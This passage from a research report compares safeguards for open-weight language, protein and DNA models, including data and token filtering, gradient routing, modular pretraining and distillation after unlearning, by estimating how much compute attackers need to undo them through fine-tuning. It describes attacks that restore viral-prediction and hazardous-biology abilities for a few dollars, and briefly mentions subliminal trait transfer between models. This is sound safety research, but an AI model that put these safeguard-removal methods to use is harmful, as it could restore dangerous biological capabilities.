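Biologists had already labeled the protein database, so the protein study didn't need a classifier like the one that took most of the compute in O'Brien and colleagues' filter. The all-virus filter only has to drop the entries labeled as viral, which takes almost no GPU compute. The viruses-and-relatives filter also needs a search for similar sequences. Maiwald and colleagues don't report how much compute this search took, but such programs usually run on ordinary processors.

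If defender compute means only the extra GPU compute, the ratio of defender to attacker compute is therefore close to zero, the most favorable for the defender of any safeguard covered so far. The ratio is low because filtering adds almost no GPU compute. Removing the filter from the largest model costs less than $80, and the ratio would still be close to zero if removal cost $8. LLMU, the unlearning method with a compute ratio of at least 30, looks far worse by this measure, but $80 would stop hardly any attacker who can afford the five cents needed to undo LLMU.

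A developer who has to repeat pretraining to apply the filter would spend about $19,000 on the largest model at the same prices. The ratio would then be between 240 and 400, as calculated earlier for the whole pretraining run. For the 150-million-parameter model, it would be between 800 and 1,200 (author's own arithmetic).

Besides costing the developer money, filtering out viral data weakens the model for researchers who study viruses for legitimate reasons, such as vaccine design. Each of them can restore it with the same fine-tuning an attacker would use, at about the same cost.

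### How far the figures carry over

The team trained only one model for each combination of size and filter, because pretraining is expensive. Two runs that differ only in their random starting weights can have somewhat different abilities, so chance may account for part of the difference between sizes. This matters most for the growth exponents, which were estimated from three points.

The attack may also have been inefficient. Maiwald and colleagues used almost the same fine-tuning settings at every size and didn't look for the most efficient attack on each model. They tested only fine-tuning that updates all parameters, and they acknowledge that more efficient methods may exist. The exponents therefore describe one attack, which may not be the best available at each size.

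Longer pretraining, by contrast, would probably leave an attacker with more to recover. In the 650-million-parameter model, the gap in viral prediction error left by the viruses-and-relatives filter grew from 0.058 after 25,000 steps to 0.147 after 150,000. The original ESM-2 models trained for 500,000 steps, more than three times as many as these models. Nobody has measured how much more compute an attacker would need after longer pretraining.

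All of the models share one architecture, and ESM-2 is weaker on viral proteins than other protein models. Some newer designs look up related proteins while making a prediction. A user could give such a model viral proteins directly, much as O'Brien and colleagues supplied documents in a prompt, and might not need to fine-tune it.

The cost estimates also leave out the attacker's data and skill. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* describes data filtering as slowing or deterring adversaries without blocking them. It also identifies the use of language models to help remove such safeguards as a growing risk. If coding agents can do the technical work, attackers need less skill, and the compute cost becomes a better estimate of the total cost.

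None of these scores measures the ability to cause harm, and no benchmark yet connects a change in prediction error or mutation correlation to the risk that someone builds a dangerous virus. A model counts as recovered here once it regains its twin's scores, but even the twin may be of little use to an attacker.

### Fine-tuning Evo 2

Two studies from 2025 attacked Evo 2, a released genomic language model that reads and predicts DNA instead of proteins. Its developers had left the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes out of its training data. Both studies used the version with 7 billion parameters, more than twice the size of the largest model that Maiwald and colleagues trained. Neither study had an unfiltered version for comparison, so their results can't establish when the model had fully recovered the capabilities lost to filtering.

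In *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Evo 2 on the genomes of 110 viruses that infect humans. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely letters the model is choosing between. DNA has four letters, so a model that guesses at random has a perplexity of 4.

Fine-tuning lowered the model's median perplexity from 3.84 to 2.16 on the genomes used for fine-tuning, but only from 3.83 to 3.55 on 12 viral genomes the model hadn't seen. A control model fine-tuned on viruses that infect bacteria reached 3.73 on the same 12 genomes, and the difference between the two fine-tuned models wasn't statistically significant. Most of the improvement was therefore specific to the genomes used for fine-tuning.

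The fine-tuned model also became somewhat better at predicting which mutations help an unfamiliar virus evade antibodies. It scored 0.59 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, while the original model did no better than chance. A tool built for this purpose scored 0.8, so an attacker who wanted these predictions would do better to use that.

Black and colleagues ran the attack on four H100 processors. Each step processed about 3.1 million tokens, which takes 0.13 exaFLOPs and costs about 44 cents (author's own arithmetic), but they don't give the number of steps or hours, so the total is unknown. They withheld some details of the method for safety reasons. They also had to shorten the stretch of DNA that the model reads at once, which may have damaged the model, so a better-equipped attacker might recover more.

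Wei, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, do report their budgets:

| Fine-tuning | H100-hours | Cost | ExaFLOPs | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 steps | 0.72 | $3 | 0.54 | Perplexity on an unseen species fell to the level of harmless DNA |
| 2,000 steps | 28.9 | $116 | 21.5 | Average mutation correlation rose from 0.034 to 0.164 |

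The author calculated the costs at $4 an hour and the exaFLOPs using 6ND. The processors ran at about 21% of their peak speed. At the 34% that Maiwald and colleagues assume, the longer run would cost $71, which is within their range for the 3-billion-parameter protein model. The two results aren't equivalent, however. Wei and colleagues compared Evo 2 with ESM-2, which is a different kind of model and fairly weak on viruses, and they describe the correlation Evo 2 reached as modest.

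The 50-step result depended on how closely the fine-tuning data resembled the target. The model learned to predict an unseen species after training on other species in the same genus. When Wei and colleagues held back a whole genus, 1,000 steps of fine-tuning lowered perplexity by about 20% in one virus family, but it stayed higher than for harmless DNA. In another family, 2,000 steps made no significant difference.

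Similarly, the protein study found that, at 650 million parameters, filtering out some virus families had little effect on predictions for the families that remained in the data. In both kinds of model, ability with one group of viruses seems to depend largely on data from that group or its close relatives. Maiwald and colleagues find this encouraging for a different safeguard, restricting access to data on the most dangerous viruses. An attacker with unlimited compute but no suitable sequences would have trouble recovering the ability by fine-tuning.

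Wei and colleagues also found an attack on Evo 2 that needs no fine-tuning. They fitted a simple statistical formula to the model's internal activations, using 5,600 laboratory measurements of viral mutations. Its predictions for other mutations in the same experiments had a correlation of 0.159, close to the results from 2,000 steps of fine-tuning and from the unfiltered protein model. The researchers take this as a sign that Evo 2 had learned something about viral mutations despite the filter.

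A comparison that Wei and colleagues ran suggests a more cautious reading. They applied the same procedure to Llama 3.1 8B, a text model that its developers didn't train to read DNA. They report a 53% advantage for Evo 2, which implies a correlation of about 0.10 for Llama (author's own arithmetic). Roughly two-thirds of Evo 2's score was therefore available without a DNA model, presumably because the laboratory measurements contain much of the information. Evo 2 supplied the rest, and extracting it took almost no compute.

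## Token-level filtering and confining knowledge to removable parameters

Filtering a protein database is simple because every entry is labeled by organism. Text is harder to filter because one document can mix dangerous and harmless material. An article about farming may contain one sentence on a disease, and half of a medical paper may be ordinary statistics. A filter that works on whole documents must either keep the dangerous parts or discard the harmless ones. Some researchers therefore filter individual tokens. Others let the model learn the dangerous material but confine it to a small set of parameters, which the developer deletes before release.

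### Filtering tokens

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They wanted models that were bad at medicine but still good at biology. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on educational web pages, using more text for larger models.

Only about 23% of the documents contained no medical tokens. A document classifier flagged 18% of the documents, but only half of their tokens were medical, so dropping those documents would have removed as much non-medical text as medical text.

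Nobody can label billions of tokens by hand, so Rathi and Radford automated the work in three stages:

1. **Find medical features.** A sparse autoencoder breaks a model's activations into thousands of separate features, many of which match a recognizable topic. Rathi and Radford had language models describe and sort the features of Google's Gemma 2 9B, and kept 600 that concerned medicine.
2. **Label a sample.** A token counts as medical if it strongly activates at least two of these features. A neighboring token needs to activate only one, so the method catches whole phrases such as "insert the catheter".
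3. **Train a cheaper classifier on the sample.** The final classifier joins two language models of 224 million parameters each, one reading forward and one backward. It needs both directions because the words on either side determine whether "virus" refers to biology or computing.

The developer can then either mask or remove medical tokens during pretraining. With masking, the model reads the tokens but isn't trained to predict them. Removal also replaces them with a placeholder, so the model never sees them. This leaves gaps in the text, but it suppressed medical ability more than masking did.

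The largest filtered models scored around chance on Indian and American medical exam questions. Among the other subjects tested, only their biology scores fell, and only slightly. Token removal also made refusals easier to teach. After the same refusal training, the filtered model refused medical questions about twice as often as an unfiltered one, and it did not refuse ordinary requests noticeably more often.

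The larger the protected model, the smaller the classifier's compute is relative to pretraining. At 20 training tokens per parameter, pretraining the 1.8-billion-parameter model takes about 396 exaFLOPs. Running the classifier over the same text takes about 33 exaFLOPs, or 8%, and training the classifier's two language models takes another 48. For a model with 70 billion parameters, running the classifier would take only 0.2% of pretraining compute (author's own arithmetic). The developer also has to filter from the beginning. In tests on smaller models, starting 40% of the way through training made masking about ten times less effective.

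### What a 7,000-fold slowdown measures

At 1.8 billion parameters, Rathi and Radford report a "compute slowdown" on medical text of more than 7,000 for token removal and about 30 for document filtering. They calculate it by comparing the filtered model with unfiltered ones:

slowdown = compute used to train the filtered model ÷ compute an unfiltered model needs to predict medical text equally well

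Dividing 396 exaFLOPs by 7,000 gives 0.057 exaFLOPs, enough to train an unfiltered model of about 22 million parameters. After token removal, the large model therefore predicts medical text about as well as an unfiltered model one-eightieth its size. After document filtering, it does about as well as an unfiltered model with 330 million parameters (author's own arithmetic, again at 20 tokens per parameter).

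The exact figure of 7,000 is uncertain. Training an unfiltered model with 61 million parameters, the smallest size in the stated range, would take about 0.45 exaFLOPs, so any slowdown above roughly 900 appears to depend on extrapolating the curve below that size (author's own arithmetic).

A slowdown of 7,000 measures how little medicine the model knows. It doesn't mean that an attacker needs 7,000 times as much compute to teach the model the rest, because the attacker only trains the finished model on medical papers and doesn't repeat the filtered pretraining run.

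Rathi and Radford ran this attack too. They fine-tuned each model on medical papers until it predicted such text as well as the unfiltered model, choosing the learning rate that got there in the fewest steps. They also attacked a model protected by RMU, the unlearning method that scrambles activations on hazardous text. Their text gives the results for the largest models relative to RMU:

| Safeguard | Slowdown | Tokens needed for recovery, relative to RMU |
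|---|---|---|
| RMU | Not applicable | 1 |
| Document filtering | About 30 | 1.5 |
| Token masking | Not stated | 3 |
| Token removal | Over 7,000 | 13 |

Switching from document filtering to token removal multiplies the slowdown by more than 230, but multiplies the number of tokens an attacker needs by less than nine.

Suppose that undoing RMU takes 100 steps (an invented number) of 40,960 tokens, the batch size in these attacks. Undoing document filtering would then take 6 million tokens and cost about 22 cents. Undoing token removal would take 53 million tokens and cost $1.92. The compute needed for token removal, 0.58 exaFLOPs, is 0.15% of pretraining compute for a model with a 7,000-fold slowdown (author's own arithmetic, at the usual utilization and price).

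The paper plots the token counts but doesn't state them in the text, so a compute ratio isn't available. The ratio would fall below one only if recovery took more than 3 billion tokens, because fine-tuning on 3 billion tokens would use as much compute as running the classifier (author's own arithmetic).

Document filtering compares much less favorably with RMU in Rathi and Radford's study than in other studies. O'Brien and colleagues found that it withstood over ten times as much fine-tuning as methods applied after pretraining, while Rathi and Radford measured an advantage of only 1.5 times. Part of the reason may be that Rathi and Radford's document filter left in the medical passages of documents it didn't flag. They also tuned the attack to each model, which O'Brien and colleagues did not do.

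### Gradient routing

Both kinds of filtering depend on accurate labels. If the classifier misses a hazardous passage, the model learns from it like any other text. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) proposed a method that can tolerate such mistakes. The method blocks some of the parameter updates from chosen examples, so the model learns from them mainly in a region the developer has set aside. The developer deletes that region after training.

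The method relies on an effect called absorption. Once part of a model specializes in a subject, it also handles unlabeled examples of that subject. The rest of the model then makes fewer errors on those examples, so it learns less from them.

The main language test of gradient routing used a 28-million-parameter model trained on children's stories, and the aim was to remove what the model learned from stories that mention trees or forests. When every such story was labeled, filtering best withstood retraining on 64 of them, and gradient routing did about as well as RMU after the researchers adjusted for gradient routing's general loss of ability. When some labels were missing, gradient routing beat filtering, but it also made the model worse at the other stories.

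In a larger test, on a 0.7-billion-parameter model, the researchers routed 20 virology-related words. Deleting the region damaged prediction of ordinary text even more than prediction of hazardous biology papers. A short round of ordinary training repaired most of the general damage. After further training on two hazardous papers, the model's error was still 0.182 above its original level on such papers and 0.032 above it on ordinary text. This suggests the method removed some knowledge, but an attack using only two papers is far too weak to establish how much training full recovery would take.

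### Selective gradient masking

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, changed the method and measured full recovery. They trained a 254-million-parameter model on 3.7 billion tokens of English Wikipedia and tried to remove biology, which made up 3.7% of the text. In each layer they reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 units in the layer's other main component, the multilayer perceptron (MLP). Training then depended on an article's label:

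- **Biology:** the whole model makes the prediction, but only the reserved parameters change.
- **Confidently not biology:** the reserved parameters are switched off, so the rest of the model learns to work without them.
- **Everything else:** training proceeds as normal. This group contained 90% of the non-biology articles, including some with biology in them.

At the end, the researchers set the reserved parameters to zero. They compared the result with RMU and two document filters. The weak filter dropped only biology articles, while the strict one also dropped medicine, chemistry and environmental science. Then they fine-tuned each model on an equal mixture of biology and other text until it predicted biology as well as an unfiltered model:

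| Safeguard | Biology tokens needed for recovery | ExaFLOPs | Cost | Share of pretraining compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 13 million | 0.04 | $0.13 | 0.7% |
| Weak filter | 85 million | 0.26 | $0.86 | 4.6% |
| Strict filter | 92 million | 0.28 | $0.93 | 5.0% |
| Selective gradient masking | 92 million | 0.28 | $0.93 | 5.0% |

The author's own calculations produced the last three columns, counting both halves of the fine-tuning mixture and assuming one pass over Wikipedia in pretraining.

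A recovery fraction of 5% is more than ten times the highest in the protein study. Relearning the subject took about two-thirds as many biology tokens as the whole training set contained (author's arithmetic). The attack still cost less than a dollar because the model is tiny.

Selective masking didn't make the training run longer, but the finished model knew only about as much general material as an ordinary model trained with 5% less compute. Shilov and colleagues also give this penalty as 6%. Making up for it would take about 0.28 to 0.34 exaFLOPs, so the compute ratio is between 1.0 and 1.2 (author's own arithmetic). That is close to parity, but the amount involved is only 93 cents.

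Filtering takes less compute to implement than the other method, and the same amount to undo. Both methods used labels from Wikipedia's classification service, so filtering added almost no compute. The training time it freed went to other subjects, and the filtered models' general knowledge improved as much as it would have with 10% to 15% more compute.

In exchange for its penalty, masking removes knowledge more precisely. On the neighboring subjects of medicine, chemistry and environmental science, the masked model performed like an ordinary one trained with 38% less compute, while the strictly filtered model performed like one trained with 67% less. The masked model also knew less biology than either filtered model. The weak filter did the least damage to the neighboring subjects, equivalent to 7% less compute, but let more biology through.

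The benefit is clearer when labels are missing. In a separate test, Shilov and colleagues tried to remove Spanish from a small bilingual model while leaving 20% of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, unlabeled. After deletion, the model knew as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000 tokens. If a filter had missed the same text, the model would have learned from all 144 million tokens. This leakage shrank as models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters, although even the largest of these models is very small.

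The masked model might have resisted fine-tuning only because it was slightly worse at everything. To test this, the researchers stopped training the filtered models early, when their general knowledge matched the masked model's, and attacked them again. The masked model recovered about as slowly as the weakly filtered one. But its error fell faster at first, which suggests that some of its biology knowledge was only superficially removed.

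### Modular pretraining

Selective masking reserves parameters inside a standard model, whereas *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) adds new ones. Its method, GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules), adds a small module to each layer for every restricted subject. When the model trains on a virology paper, the main network and the virology module make the prediction together. Training on that paper always updates the module but updates the main network only some of the time (half the time in the main experiments). On general text, GRAM sometimes switches on a random module so that the main network learns to work with or without it.

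GRAM is meant to give different users different abilities from a single model. With four restricted subjects, a developer who relied on filtering would need five pretraining runs, one with none of the subjects and one for each. GRAM needs only one run, so it takes a fifth of the compute.

That saving matters much less for open weights, because a developer who publishes only one version, with no restricted subjects in it, needs only one filtered training run. If the developer also wants an unrestricted model for their own use, filtering requires two training runs, while GRAM requires one.

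GRAM's extra parameters would add about 1.4% to the training compute of the 800-million-parameter model (this report's own arithmetic, from the module sizes and how often each is active). Roland and colleagues trained on slightly less text to cancel this out, which leaves the model with a small loss in ability. They measure ability as the share of an ordinary model's training needed to match GRAM's performance. They call this share a compute ratio, but it is unrelated to the ratio of defender to attacker compute.

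Their most detailed results come from a 26-million-parameter model trained on children's stories, with four story topics as the restricted subjects. MaxEnt, the unlearning method in the comparison, trains an already trained model further so that it spreads its predictions evenly on restricted text.

| Method | Topics kept | Topics removed | Removed topics after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 95% | 77% | 86% |
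| Filtering | 96% | 78% | 87% |
| MaxEnt | 93% | 84% | 98% |

Removal looks weak even with filtering because stories on different topics share so much language. Fine-tuning on 128 stories from each topic almost completely undid MaxEnt but closed less than half of the gap for GRAM and filtering.

Roland and colleagues repeated the comparison on real text about virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. GRAM again performed about as well as filtering, and fine-tuning reversed most of what MaxEnt had done. Each attack used about 0.5 million tokens from one subject, repeated up to 200 times. At 800 million parameters, this would take at most 0.5 exaFLOPs and cost $1.70 (author's own arithmetic). But the experiment measured how much ability returned from a fixed sample, so it doesn't show how much compute recovery would take. The researchers expect an attacker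 with much more data or compute to recover some ability even from a filtered model.

GRAM's advantage over filtering, like that of selective masking, appears when labels are missing. With only half of the text labeled, a 400-million-parameter GRAM model scored 60% on the removed subjects, compared with 85% for a filtered model. Its general ability was slightly lower, at 96% compared with 99%.

The methods above all require a new pretraining run. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) adapts selective masking to models that already contain the hazardous knowledge. It works on mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few of many subnetworks called experts. Hazardous text trains only a removable group of experts. General text trains the remaining experts while that group is switched off, and the hazardous knowledge already in the remaining experts is supposed to decay.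 Starting from an existing model avoids a new pretraining run, but it also makes the method more like unlearning. If the decay is incomplete, an attacker may be able to reverse it with little compute.

Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026), published after the company released its open-weight model Inkling, calls reducing dangerous capabilities through data curation or later training "an active research question rather than an established solution". For Inkling, the company relied on safety tests, including a fine-tuning study meant to bring out the model's worst-case capabilities. The company concluded that the release was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models.

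### Does recovery take a larger share of pretraining in larger models?

Rathi and Radford found that larger filtered models needed a smaller share of their pretraining compute to recover. Maiwald and colleagues found the opposite in protein models and point out the contradiction.

The studies scaled pretraining differently, which could explain much of the disagreement. Every protein model trained on about 315 billion tokens, while Rathi and Radford gave larger models proportionally more text. Between 150 million and 650 million parameters, the number of tokens the protein models needed for recovery rose by a factor of 2.3 to 4, and so did its share of pretraining tokens. If pretraining tokens had grown in proportion to parameters, by a factor of 4.3, that share would have fallen by 8% to 46% (author's own arithmetic).

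This calculation assumes that longer pretraining wouldn't have left more to recover, but it probably would have. The different scaling could therefore explain all of the disagreement or only part of it.

For an attacker's budget, the absolute amount of compute needed for recovery matters more than its share of pretraining compute, and the studies may agree that this amount rises with model size. It did in the protein models. In Rathi and Radford's experiments, pretraining compute grew by a factor of almost 900 between the smallest and largest models, so recovery compute also rose unless its share fell by more than that factor (author's own arithmetic).

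Roland and colleagues found that both filtered and GRAM models resisted fine-tuning better as they grew from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, but the attacker's sample stayed at about 0.5 million tokens. That was equal to 22% of the text on each restricted subject in the smallest model's training data, but only 0.2% in the largest model's (author's own arithmetic). Some of the added resistance may therefore come from the attack becoming weaker relative to the model.

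## Distilling an unlearned model into a new one

Data filtering, token removal and gradient masking all have to begin before or during pretraining. A developer who has already trained a model on unfiltered data can still get some of the same protection through distillation, which means training a new model (the student) to imitate the outputs of the existing one (the teacher). In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025), Lee, Foote and colleagues applied ordinary unlearning to the teacher before distilling it. One setting in their method controls how much compute the developer uses, so their results come closer than most to showing how much protection extra compute adds.

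Instead of learning from the token that actually came next in a text, the student sees the probabilities that the teacher assigns to the possible next tokens, and learns to reproduce them. The loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, summed over the vocabulary:

KL = Σ p_teacher × ln(p_teacher ÷ p_student)

It is zero when the two models' outputs match exactly. Companies use distillation mainly to make small, cheap models out of large ones, but in these experiments the student was as large as the teacher.

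### Same outputs, different weights

Lee and colleagues motivate distillation with an experiment on what knowledge remains in a model after unlearning. They pretrained a 100-million-parameter model on about 2 billion tokens of English and Korean, and a second one on English only. The English-only model is the ideal result of unlearning Korean. They then trained two student models to match its outputs on text in both languages, one starting from the bilingual model's weights and the other from random weights.

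Both students ended up with outputs nearly identical to those of the English-only model. But when the researchers fine-tuned them on Korean, the student that had started from the bilingual model regained the language quickly, while the one that had started from random weights learned it about as slowly as the English-only model. A similar experiment with arithmetic, in which multiplication and division were the unwanted skills, gave the same result.

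Bruce Lee, the paper's first author, explains this in a later essay, *Bitter lessons from distillation robustifies unlearning*. Unlearning hides knowledge but leaves the structure that supports it in the weights. A student with random weights starts without that structure and develops only what it needs to reproduce the teacher's outputs. If those outputs contain no Korean, the student has nothing to learn Korean from.

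### The procedure

Starting from random weights is expensive, so Lee and colleagues developed a version that keeps part of the old model. They call it UNDO (unlearn, noise, distill on outputs):

1. Apply an ordinary unlearning method to the finished model. For most tests this was MaxEnt, which evens out the model's predictions on unwanted text.
2. Damage a copy of the unlearned model by shrinking all its weights and adding random noise.
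3. Train the damaged copy to match the unlearned model's outputs. Stop when it regains 95% of the teacher's performance on the material to keep, or after one pass through the pretraining data.

The second step follows a simple formula:

new weights = (1 − α) × unlearned weights + α × β × random weights

The damage ranges from none at α = 0 to complete replacement of the old weights with random ones at α = 1. The random weights resemble those of a model before pretraining, and β sets their size. Most tests used β = 0.1, so the damage mainly shrinks the old weights. At α = 0.6, each weight keeps 40% of its value, and the added noise is 6% of the size of normal starting weights. Changing β made little difference to robustness, while raising α consistently increased both robustness and the compute needed for repair.

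Only the unlearning step needs labeled data, which came to 0.01% of the pretraining data. The distillation text can include unlabeled Korean because the teacher's predictions on Korean are nearly useless after unlearning. The teacher's prediction error rose from 3.5 to 12.4 on Korean and stayed at about 5 on English.

The saving in labels is smaller than it appears. A commenter on the researchers' forum post, *Distillation robustifies unlearning*, pointed out that a developer could train a classifier on an equally small labeled sample and use it to filter the rest of the data. O'Brien and colleagues built their filter in roughly this way.

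### When the outputs leak

The method depends on how thorough the unlearning is, since a teacher that still reveals some of the unwanted material passes it on to the student. RMU didn't suppress multiplication and division well enough, and the student distilled from that model relearned them quickly. In another failure, described in the forum post, the researchers unlearned a small model's ability to write stories about trees and then distilled the model, but the student was easy to retrain, which they say wouldn't have happened with filtered data.

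A teacher that retains unwanted knowledge can still pass it to the student after the unwanted text is removed from the distillation data. One of the researchers gave the example of a company with two data centers, one of which is secret. A harmless sentence about the known site can lead the teacher to assign some probability to the secret location too, and the student learns both. *Dataset distillation for memorized data* (2025) demonstrates a related leak with a teacher that had memorized random pairings of text and labels. Students trained on its output probabilities for some of the pairings did better than chance on others they had never seen. That teacher hadn't gone through unlearning, so the result suggests a risk when unlearning suppresses knowledge only weakly, but it doesn't refute distillation after unlearning.

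Lee's essay also cites research on subliminal learning, in which a student picks up a teacher's hidden trait from seemingly unrelated outputs. According to the essay, this happens only if both models started from the same weights, so a student with different starting weights should be safe. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026), however, found that preferences can pass between models with different starting weights, training data, sizes and architectures. A preference is much simpler than a body of technical knowledge, but using different starting weights evidently doesn't always prevent transfer.

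### What the developer spends

At its strongest setting, UNDO produced a model that resisted relearning as well as one retrained from scratch on perfectly filtered data, and Lee and colleagues put its compute at 60% to 80% of retraining. But they counted compute in training steps, and a distillation step takes more compute than a pretraining step because the teacher also has to process the text. This raises the work from six operations per parameter per token to eight.

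In the arithmetic experiments, both kinds of step used batches of the same size, so 60% to 80% of the steps would take 80% to 107% of the FLOPs, and UNDO may have saved no compute. In the language experiments, the distillation batches were smaller (240 sequences instead of 400), so the same share of steps would take 48% to 64% of the FLOPs. These FLOP percentages are this report's own estimates and assume that the teacher ran alongside the student throughout.

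Commenters on the forum post were surprised that distillation took so much compute, and one had expected it to take about 10% as much as pretraining. One of the researchers suggested that the percentage was high because they had pretrained their original models too briefly. If so, it would be lower for a fully trained commercial model.

The table compares how much training UNDO takes with the longest attacks on it. The first two rows are for α = 0.6, where repair used about 35% of the pretraining data for language and 20% for arithmetic. The third row is for a test of Google's Gemma-2-2B on the WMDP questions, with α = 0.25.

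| Unwanted subject | Parameters | Distillation tokens | Defender's exaFLOPs | Attack tokens | Attacker's exaFLOPs | Defense ÷ attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korean | 100 million | 700 million | 0.56 | 8.2 million | 0.005 | 114 |
| Multiplication and division | 300 million | 20 million | 0.048 | 1.9 million | 0.003 | 14 |
| WMDP biology or cybersecurity | 2 billion | 300 million | 4.8 | 5–20 million | 0.06–0.25 | 20–78 |

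The author calculated the exaFLOPs and the last column, assuming batches of 40 sequences for the WMDP attacks. The last column overstates the compute ratio wherever the attack didn't restore everything.

The language attack costs less than two cents. Lee and colleagues tried ten learning rates for each attack and kept the best result at every point, so an attacker who had to repeat that search would spend ten times as much. Including the cost of this search lowers the first two ratios to about 11 and 1.4 (author's arithmetic).

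If a developer was going to distill the model anyway, the only added step is the unlearning. For the language model, that took about 1.6 million tokens, so the ratio of the developer's tokens to the attacker's would be about 0.2 (author's own arithmetic, assuming equal amounts of English and Korean). This is the best case for the method, and Lee and colleagues emphasize that distillation is already common. But the student has to start from fresh or heavily damaged weights, and developers often start it from weights derived from the teacher because that improves the result (*Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, 2026). Doing so could also carry over the hidden knowledge.

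### What an extra unit of compute buys

Lee and colleagues varied α between 0.1 and 0.8 and plotted robustness against compute. Their robustness score is 0% if the attacked model performs as well on the unwanted subject as one with unlearning alone, and 100% if it performs no better than a model retrained on filtered data. They describe the relationship as roughly linear for language. For arithmetic, robustness rises faster at first and then levels off.

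In the forum discussion, a critic read the curve as showing about 50% robustness for 30% of the retraining compute, which one of the researchers accepted. Together with the strongest setting, that gives three points:

| Compute, as a share of retraining | Robustness score |
|---|---|
| Close to 0% (unlearning only) | 0% |
| About 30% | About 50% |
| 60–80% | About 100% |

The first half of the robustness takes 30 percentage points of compute, and the second half takes another 30 to 50. Each unit of compute in the second half adds as much robustness as in the first, or up to 40% less. Over the second half, a 1% rise in compute raises the robustness score by 0.7% to 1% (author's own arithmetic).

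This differs somewhat from the marginal return defined earlier, which concerns the attacker's compute. The score measures the model's performance after an attack of fixed length, so doubling it doesn't mean the attacker needs twice as many steps. Lee and colleagues plot relearning step by step but, as with TAR's inner-loop experiment, the text doesn't give the step at which each model reaches a set level of performance.

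The attacks were also too short to reveal a marginal return above 1, even if one exists. The researchers tested the models every five steps for 500 steps, so they could have observed at most a 100-fold increase in recovery time. Going from unlearning alone to UNDO at α = 0.6 multiplied the developer's compute by about 570 for language and 130 for arithmetic. Even if the unlearned model had recovered at the first test and the UNDO model only at the last, the marginal return over that range would have been 0.7 for language and 0.95 for arithmetic (author's own arithmetic).

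Distillation also can't make the student resist relearning better than a model that never saw the material, because there is nothing left to remove. This limit was low for arithmetic, where even the model that had never seen multiplication or division reached 50% after an attack costing about one cent.

### How hard the attacks were

Five hundred steps is long by the standards of earlier work. Of the ten attack studies that O'Brien and colleagues surveyed, four stopped after 20 steps or fewer. O'Brien and colleagues' own attack used 37 times as many tokens as Lee and colleagues' Korean attack, but on a far larger model. Lee and colleagues used more tokens relative to pretraining, at 0.4% of the pretraining total for language and about 2% for arithmetic, compared with 0.055% for O'Brien and colleagues (author's calculations).

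All of these attacks were forms of fine-tuning, and slow fine-tuning doesn't prove that knowledge is gone. Rosati and colleagues rescaled some of an unfiltered model's weights without changing its outputs. The model then needed 225 updates instead of 125 to reach 60% accuracy on its training questions, even though it had lost no knowledge. UNDO also shrinks weights, so part of its measured resistance might have a similar cause, although trying ten learning rates should have reduced any such effect.

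The results on Gemma-2-2B are much weaker than those on the small models. UNDO slowed relearning on both WMDP subjects, but general knowledge scores fell by about five points, and some cheaper methods offered a similar balance between robustness and general ability. More noise ruined the model:

| α | General knowledge (MMLU) after distillation |
|---|---|
| 0 (original model) | 55% |
| 0.25 | 49% |
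| 0.35 | 37% |
| 0.6 | 25% |

The last score is what guessing would produce. Lee and colleagues blame a lack of compute and of access to Google's training data. Their distillation took about seven hours on one H200 and used 300 million tokens, or 0.015% of the 2 trillion Google used in pretraining. If Gemma needed the same 20% to 35% of its pretraining data as the small models did at α = 0.6, distillation would take 6,400 to 11,200 exaFLOPs and cost $21,000 to $37,000. The attacks in the WMDP test cost less than a dollar each (author's arithmetic, at the usual utilization and price). Nobody has tested how much an attacker would need after distillation at that scale.

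### Later work

No published study from 2026 appears to repeat UNDO on a larger model or to attack it with more compute. The most similar method is SHIFT (Luong and Chen, 2026, *Unlearning by Extrapolating a Shrink-and-Heal Lookahead*). It also shrinks a model's weights and briefly retrains it, but it uses the result only to estimate what the model would predict without the unwanted data, then trains the original model toward those predictions. SHIFT removes material learned in fine-tuning, and it needs a copy of the weights from before the model learned it. A developer whose model learned hazardous biology throughout pretraining has no such copy. *DUET* (2026) also uses distillation for unlearning, but it tests robustness only with prompts telling the model to ignore earlier instructions, a much weaker attack than fine-tuning.

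Whether the method could work with less compute is disputed. The critic on the forum called 30% of retraining compute "brutally expensive" for half the robustness, and guessed that noise aimed at the right weights could achieve nearly full robustness with 1%. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) offers some support for this guess, finding that resistance to relearning is predicted less reliably by how far unlearning moves a model's weights than by whether the changes concentrate on weights that matter for the unwanted subject. UNDO damages every weight equally, so much of the distillation compute probably goes into repairing parts of the model that had little to do with that subject.

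Lee is more pessimistic. He thinks removing knowledge requires damaging the weights, but that this damage doesn't guarantee removal. He also thinks it is probably impossible to unlearn a finished model cheaply and robustly with current kinds of networks. He suggested applying unlearning during pretraining instead, before the knowledge forms. Glarou and Jaggi's method of suppressing knowledge during pretraining comes close to this, but they tested it only on small models.

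## Whether more defender spending buys more attacker cost

The table below lists the safeguards from the previous sections, with compute in exaFLOPs. "Extra" is the compute used to install the safeguard, and "pretraining" is the compute used to train the underlying model. A dagger (†) marks a figure that the researchers published. The others are estimates made for this report, which assume 34% utilization, $4 per H100-hour and, for Llama 3, Meta's stated 15 trillion pretraining tokens. "Missing" means that the published figures aren't enough to make an estimate.

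| Defense | Parameters | Extra | Pretraining | Largest attack resisted | Cheapest successful attack | Compute ratio | Recovery fraction | Cost to undo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training (illustrative) | 8 billion | 2.2 | 720,000 | Missing | 0.032 | 70 | Under 0.0001% | Under $0.50† |
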